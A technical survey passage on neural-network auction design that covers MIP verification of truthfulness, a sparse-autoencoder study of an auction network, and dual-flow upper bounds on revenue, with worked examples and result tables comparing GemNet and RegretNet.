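When the property being tested doesn't involve such products, a MIP can search all profiles at once. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) does this for agents deciding whether to build a project that costs 1. The mechanism builds the project if the agents' values add up to at least 1, charges VCG payments and returns as much of the money as it can. A network computes each agent's refund from the other agents' reports, so the mechanism is truthful whatever the network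 computes. The network can still fail by refunding more than the mechanism collected, or by leaving the agents with too little of the attainable welfare.

Guo alternates between training the network and using the MIP to find the type profiles that violate these two requirements most, which are then used as training examples. The MIP needs a binary variable for every hidden unit and every agent, so the network has to be tiny. Tiny networks often train badly from random starting weights, so Guo trains a larger network, prunes it and continues with the pruned network.

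With four agents, a network with five hidden units guaranteed the agents two-thirds of the attainable welfare, to within 0.0001. This matches a conjectured upper limit and improves on the best earlier mechanism, which guaranteed 0.625. For ten agents, the worst case of one mechanism was 0.685 when calculated with the MIP, but testing on 10,000 random profiles would have given an estimate of 0.765.

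Guo and colleagues used this approach to check truthfulness in single-item auctions with correlated bidders. A single-item auction is DSIC if a winner who raises its bid still wins, and if every winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. For each bidder and each alternative outcome, in which a particular other bidder wins or nobody does, a MIP searches for a case where the bidder wins but would cause that outcome by raising its bid. Five bidders require 25 such programs. If none finds a violation, the auction is truthful for every possible bid, not just those on a grid.

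Each violation is a pair of bids, a lower one that wins and a higher one that loses. Further training penalises the network when the lower bid gets a larger share of the item than the higher one. On most distributions this further training was unnecessary. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten training runs passed verification without it, so it was enough to train again from new random weights.

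Two distributions built to defeat the method were harder. On one, where the upper bound on revenue was 0.468, the best auction that passed after ordinary training earned 0.452. Training on counterexamples made other networks pass, but the best of those also earned 0.452. The highest revenue, 0.463, came from a network that still failed after this training and needed a repair that solves more MIPs after bids are submitted. On the other distribution, training on counterexamples raised the best revenue of a verified auction from 0.435 to 0.441.

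The main networks had two hidden layers of 20 units each. Guo and colleagues also verified ten RegretNet auctions for five bidders, whose allocation networks had two layers of 50 units. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes, and all ten passed without training on counterexamples.

The method also works for identical units if each bidder wants only one. When the items differ, an auction can satisfy the condition on raised bids and still reward lying. An and Du list certification as an open problem in the field because truthfulness has to hold over a continuous range of types.

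### Looking inside the network

Another way to examine a trained auction is to study its internal computations. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, did this for a CITransNet with two bidders and five items. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity in one hidden layer as a combination of a few features from a long list, here at most 32 of 512 for each bidder-item pair. Running the auction on the rewritten activity hardly changed its allocations and payments.

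A language model then described each feature in words, such as "active when a bidder wins most items and pays little." The descriptions were only moderately accurate. When a language model used them to predict whether a feature was active, 63% of its positive predictions were right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Changing the features gives stronger evidence. Kong and colleagues switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it, and found 165 features that moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility steadily in the expected direction. Strengthening 26 of these significantly increased regret, and strengthening 17 reduced it. Doubling the feature in the example raised average regret by 0.033.

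Such results can point to the part of a network that creates incentives to lie, but they do not measure regret any better than a search does. Kong et al. estimated regret with 20 starts and 200 steps of size 0.001. You et al. had found that a search with CITransNet's settings, which used 100 starts and the same number and size of steps, missed most of the regret. A tester could start a search at profiles where regret-raising features are active, but it is not yet known whether this finds more profitable lies than random sampling.

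### An order of tests

A designer can start with the cheapest tests and stop as soon as the auction fails one.

1. **Check revenue and participation on fresh profiles.** No truthful auction can earn more than a proven ceiling, so revenue clearly above one shows that the auction rewards lying or violates IR. Revenue below the ceiling shows nothing about truthfulness.

2. **Try false reports for one item at a time.** If this finds more regret than the training log shows, the logged figure is wrong. The test misses lies that work only when a bidder changes several reports together.

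3. **Run a guided gradient search.** The designer should add random starts, try several step sizes, and increase the number of starts and steps until the estimate stops rising. The results should include the total regret as a share of revenue, the average for different kinds of types, and the maximum. All of these remain lower estimates.

4. **Solve MIPs where the network allows it.** With one item, this can settle the matter for all bids. With several, the designer can certify the profiles where the search found the most regret, plus a random sample. If exact regret on the random sample is twice the searched figure, the search has probably missed about half elsewhere too. The certificates guarantee nothing about other profiles.

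5. **Repeat the search on other distributions.** Real bidders may differ from the prior, and bidders who learn to lie change the distribution of bids. An auction can pass under one prior and fail under another, and no list of priors is complete.

The designer must then decide how much regret is acceptable. A gain of 0.001 on items worth about 1 may be too small to justify searching for the lie in a single auction, but a bidder who takes part thousands of times a day can learn the lie by trial and error. If the items differ and the rules must be truthful at every profile, the designer needs an auction that is truthful by construction, because passing all five tests is not enough.

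## Bounding the revenue a better auction could earn

The revenue of an exactly truthful auction shows what a seller can earn, but not how much more a better auction would earn. GemNet's training can stop at a local optimum, and even ten runs that end near the same revenue may all have missed the same better auction. An upper bound on revenue must hold for every truthful auction, including those nobody has tried. The design LP provides such a bound because every linear program has a *dual*, a second program in which any feasible solution gives an upper bound on the optimum of the first.

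### How the payments cancel

For one bidder, with its rivals' reports fixed, the designer picks a multiplier λ(v, r) ≥ 0 for each true type v and each false report r. The multiplier applies to the constraint that v gains nothing by reporting r. Staying out counts as another report, one that brings no items and costs nothing, so IR is also one of these constraints.

In a truthful auction, a bidder with valuation v gets at least as much utility from reporting v as from reporting any other r. If we multiply this difference in utility by a nonnegative λ(v, r) and add the result to expected revenue for every v and r, the total is therefore at least the auction's expected revenue.

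The total still contains the auction's unknown payments. If f(v) is the probability of the profile, the payment of type v has the coefficient

f(v) + Σ λ(w, v) − Σ λ(v, r),

where the first sum runs over the types w that could pose as v and the second over v's own lies. If this coefficient is not zero, the total has no upper limit, because nothing else restricts the payment. The designer must therefore choose multipliers that make it zero for every type. This condition is called *flow conservation*, because λ(v, r) behaves like an amount of probability that flows from v to r. Each type receives f(v) from a source, plus whatever arrives from other types, and passes all of it on to other types or to the exit, which is the option of staying out.

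Once the payments cancel, only the allocation remains. Each item j that type v wins counts for its *virtual value*

Φⱼ(v) = vⱼ − (1/f(v))·Σ λ(w, v)·(wⱼ − vⱼ).

The subtracted term is the cost of temptation. Giving item j to type v makes v's report more attractive to a type w that values the item more, and the flow from w to v measures how much that costs the seller. No allocation does better than giving each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if all the virtual values are negative. Writing Φᵢⱼ for bidder i's virtual value for item j, this gives

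revenue ≤ E[Σⱼ max(0, maxᵢ Φᵢⱼ)].

With the best possible flow, the bound equals the LP optimum.

Cai, Devanur and Weinberg worked out this argument for BIC in *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018). Under BIC, each bidder has a single flow because the constraints average over the rivals' types. DSIC needs a separate flow for every combination of rivals' reports, which lowers the ceiling on revenue but makes the dual program far larger.

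### Two small examples

Suppose two bidders each value one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Myerson's auction earns 1.5. The table shows four flows, scaled so that each type receives one unit from the source. Anything a type does not send to the other type goes to the exit.

| Flow | Virtual value of the low type | Virtual value of the high type | Ceiling on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type sends anything to the other | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
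| The high type sends half to the low type | 0.5 | 2 | 1.625 |
| The high type sends everything to the low type | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each type sends half of its flow to the other | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |

At least one bidder has the high value in three quarters of cases, so the third flow gives a ceiling of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. Myerson's auction reaches this ceiling, so it is optimal. The first flow accounts for only one lie, staying out, and its ceiling is the average of the higher value. The fourth flow is a poor choice, but its ceiling of 2.25 is still valid.

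With two items, the flow has to spread over several kinds of lies. In Yao's example, two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. When the rival values both items at 1, a good flow for the other bidder splits the one unit that starts at the type with two high values equally between the two types with one high value. Each of these then has 1.5 units and sends them all to the type with two low values. The type that values only the first item highly receives 0.5 units from a type that values the second item at 1 more, so its virtual value for the second item is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The type with two low values receives 1.5 units from each type with one high value, so its virtual value for either item is 1 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.5.

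If the rival values an item at 2, the flow puts no weight on lies about that item and otherwise works as in the single-item example. Each item that at least one bidder values at 2 contributes 2 to the ceiling, and there are 1.5 such items on average, for a total of 3. An item that neither bidder values at 2 contributes 0.5 when exactly one bidder values the other item at 2. This happens in a quarter of cases, so it adds 0.125 on average. The ceiling is therefore 3.125, which is what the explicit DSIC auction of Liu and colleagues earns. They used flows of this kind to prove their general result for two possible values, and Mertzanidis and Terzoglou used the same technique for BIC.

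### Letting a network choose the flow

Nobody knows how to write down a good flow for most priors, and a solver cannot easily find one on a fine grid. With two bidders, two items and 50 values per item, the dual has 31 billion multipliers, one for each truthfulness constraint. Small errors also matter, because multipliers that violate conservation even slightly do not give a valid bound on revenue.

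In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues introduced a method that avoids both difficulties. A neural network takes the rivals' values as input and returns, for every type, the fraction of its flow that goes to each other type and to the exit. A softmax makes the fractions add up to 1. The amounts then follow from a system of linear equations. If μ(v) is the total flow through type v and π(w, v) is the fraction that w passes to v, then

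μ(v) = f(v) + Σ π(w, v)·μ(w), summing over w.

The method solves these equations and sets λ(w, v) = π(w, v)·μ(w). In the fourth row of the table, each type passes on half of its flow, so μ = 1 + μ/2 for both types. This gives μ = 2, and each type sends one unit to the other. The equations have exactly one solution as long as every type sends at least a small fraction of its flow to the exit. Jiang and colleagues lowered this minimum from 0.01 to 0.000005 during training.

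Each training step draws a batch of type profiles, calculates the highest non-negative virtual value for each item and adjusts the network to lower the average total. Training doesn't have to search for misreports or balance revenue against a penalty. Any fractions the network outputs produce a flow that satisfies conservation, and every such flow gives a valid upper bound on revenue. If the optimum is 1.5, an untrained network may give a loose bound such as 2.25, but its bound cannot fall below 1.5. A poorly trained RegretNet, by contrast, can produce an auction whose reported revenue is higher than any truthful auction could earn.

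This guarantee holds only if the final figure covers every profile on the grid, because an average over a training batch only estimates the ceiling. The computer solves the equations in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors should be far too small to affect the comparisons below, but a formal proof would need exact arithmetic.

### From the grid to continuous values

On a grid that rounds values up, even a perfect flow gives a revenue ceiling that is too high for real bidders. *Lifting* removes part of this error when values are uniform. Jiang and colleagues divide every cell into smaller cells and copy the flow, so that each type sends flow only to types in the same position within other cells. The differences wⱼ − vⱼ between these types match those between the original grid values, so the cost of temptation doesn't change. The virtual value therefore falls by exactly the amount that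 the value was rounded up. Dividing the cells ever more finely extends the argument to continuous values.

In the earlier example with one item, one buyer and five grid values, the best flow passes everything from each value to the next lower one, which gives virtual values of 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The ceiling on the grid is therefore 0.2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.36. Rounding up adds 0.1 on average, so lifting lowers the three positive virtual values to averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The ceiling drops to 0.30, compared with a true optimum of 0.25.

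For two bidders and two items with uniform values between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues obtained these ceilings:

| Values per item | Ceiling on the grid | Lifted ceiling for continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 10 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 25 | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

The exact LP provides a check on the first two rows. The network's ceiling on the grid was less than 0.01% above the LP optimum with four values per item and 0.21% above it with ten. Finer grids have no LP solution to compare against, and the network may be less accurate there. If the gap between the LP optimum and 0.876 keeps shrinking in proportion to the cell width, the optimum should be about 0.934 with 25 values and 0.905 with 50. The network's ceilings would then be about 1% and 0.3% too high.

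Jiang and colleagues also tested the seven versions of Yao's problem on which GemNet had come close to the optimum. The network matched the known optimum to four decimal places in all seven, and the fastest cases took a few seconds of training.

### How close the known auctions come

The next table compares the lifted ceilings with the revenues that Jiang and colleagues list for GemNet and RegretNet.

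| Bidders, items | GemNet | Ceiling | GemNet's largest possible shortfall | RegretNet | RegretNet's measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 | 0.001 |
| 3, 2 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 | 0.002 |

Further training therefore cannot raise the revenue of GemNet's two-bidder auction by more than 0.016 unless the auction stops being truthful. The true shortfall may be much smaller, because the ceiling also includes grid error. For one buyer and two items, the same method with 50 values per item gives a lifted ceiling of 0.558, which is 1.6% above the optimum of 0.549. That error is almost as large, in percentage terms, as the whole gap for two bidders. The two-bidder gap is thus about what one would expect if GemNet's auction were optimal, though this does not prove that it is.

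For the single buyer, a grid of 200 values per item lowered the ceiling to 0.552. The same grid for two bidders would have 1.6 billion type profiles, compared with 6.25 million for a grid of 50 values per item.

The dual also gives some information about the shape of the best auction. The upper bound is calculated as if each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, provided that value is positive. For one buyer, a map of the winning regions showed the diagonal boundary where the buyer switches to the bundle in the known optimal auction. For two bidders, the map had the same sharp boundaries as GemNet's auction, while AMenuNet's allocation looked very different. Such a map may suggest a form of auction to try, but there may be no truthful auction with that allocation.

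RegretFormer reports revenue of 0.908 for RegretNet with two bidders. This is 0.016 above the ceiling, so at least 0.016 of it must come from violations of truthfulness. The original RegretNet's 0.878 is below the ceiling. For three bidders, the listed revenue of 1.111 is also below the ceiling, so the comparison cannot show whether a truthful auction could earn it. In Yao's problem, where the exact optimum for truthful auctions is known, RegretNet's revenue exceeded it in six of the seven versions. In one of them, RegretNet earned 12.805 and the optimum was 12.740.

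### What a little regret can buy

A regret of 0.001 can accompany extra revenue of 0.016 or more. The regret may have been underestimated, but this can happen even when it is measured correctly.

Suppose one buyer's value for an item lies between 1 and 5 and is at least v with probability 1/v. Every posted price from 1 to 5 then earns 1, and no truthful mechanism earns more. The seller could also offer lotteries in which the probability of winning rises linearly from 0.02 for a value of 1 to 1 for a value of 5. At the highest truthful prices, these lotteries also earn 1.

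The seller adds a surcharge of 0.02 × (v − 1) for a buyer who reports v. The surcharge brings in 0.032 on average, and an honest buyer still never loses by taking part. A buyer who understates its value by d avoids 0.02d of the surcharge but has a lower chance of winning, which reduces its expected profit by about 0.12d². The best lie is to understate the value by about 0.08, for a gain of 0.0008. Allowing a regret of at most 0.0008 therefore raises revenue by 0.032, about 40 times as much.

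Halving the surcharge halves the extra revenue but cuts the regret to about a quarter, so the extra revenue grows with the square root of regret. The example relies on lotteries, consistent with the proof in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) that deterministic mechanisms are no longer optimal once truthfulness only has to hold approximately.

The repair formula for a single buyer, which Rahme and colleagues attribute to Nisan, sets a limit on this effect. The repaired mechanism earns at least (√P − √R)² but cannot earn more than the optimum, so

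P ≤ (√optimum + √R)².

For one buyer and two items with uniform values, allowing a regret of 0.001 could raise revenue from 0.549 to at most 0.597, an increase of nearly 9%.

If the formula also held for several bidders under DSIC, which is still an open question, a total regret of only 0.00007 could raise revenue from 0.892 to 0.908. RegretFormer's measured total regret for two bidders was about 15 times that. For three bidders, a regret of 0.002 each could account for up to 0.17 of revenue, so revenue of 1.111, though below the ceiling, is no evidence that the auction is nearly truthful. By the same formula, repairing the auction to make it truthful would guarantee revenue of only about 0.95, less than GemNet already earns.

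### Where the bound stops being useful

Lifting works only for uniform values, because it needs every cell to have the same probability. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues prove that the grid ceiling becomes valid after adding

(number of items) × (cell width) × (average inflow),

where the inflow is the amount a type receives from other types, relative to its own probability. If several bidders compete, the largest of their inflows counts.

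This correction can be large. In the example with one item and five grid values, the inflows are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2, so the correction is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This raises the ceiling from 0.36 to 0.76, which is more than the item's average value of 0.5. A finer grid doesn't help if flow still moves one grid value at a time, because the flow passes through more types and the average inflow grows. Longer jumps reduce the inflow but make the flow less precise.

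For the density that falls linearly from 2 to 0, Jiang and colleagues therefore report only grid ceilings, without the correction. With three bidders and two items, the grid ceiling is 0.760, compared with 0.733 for GemNet.

The other obstacle is the size of the grid, because the final calculation has to cover every profile. This is true even though the network has few parameters compared with the number of multipliers and training needs only samples. Training for three bidders and two items took 5 to 10 hours on up to four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The paper gives the grid for this case as 35 values per item in one place and 50 in another, so it has either 1.8 billion or 15.6 billion profiles. Two bidders and three items with 50 values each would also give 15.6 billion profiles, but each bidder would have 125,000 types, so every system of linear equations would have 125,000 unknowns. For continuous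 values, Jiang and colleagues report no ceilings for more than three bidders or more than two items.

For larger auctions, a designer can use a looser upper bound on revenue. Every DSIC auction is also BIC, so no DSIC auction can earn more than the optimum of the much smaller interim program on the same grid. In Yao's example, this bound is only 2% too high, but nobody has shown that the difference is always this small.

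A fast method that always gives a tight upper bound on revenue is unlikely to exist, because Liu and colleagues' hardness result for two items also applies to approximating the best DSIC revenue to within a user-specified error.

### Exact optima since June 2026

The optimum for two bidders and two items with values between 0 and 1 is still unknown. Okada and Mikami list it as unresolved in their November 2026 paper, citing the gap between 0.876 and 0.892. They proved their formula for values between c and c + 1, where c is at least 91/15. To do so, they found virtual values that give an upper bound on revenue equal to what their auction earns, and they checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

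A restricted version of the open case has been solved. If the seller must always sell both items, the best DSIC auction for values between 0 and 1 earns 637/810, or about 0.786. GemNet's auction can leave items unsold and earns 0.876, so that option adds at least about 0.09, more than a tenth of GemNet's revenue.

At higher values, that freedom adds almost no revenue. With c = 7, the optimal auction earns about 14.786, of which its reserve price contributes only 0.00003. A numerical upper bound that is 1% too high would have been too loose to determine whether the optimal auction includes a reserve.

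Okada and Mikami's auction may also be optimal when c is between 5/4 and 91/15, but below 5/4 the reserve interferes with the rule for splitting the items. No exact solution has appeared for three bidders and two items with values between 0 and 1, so 1.120 remains the best proven upper bound on revenue in that case.
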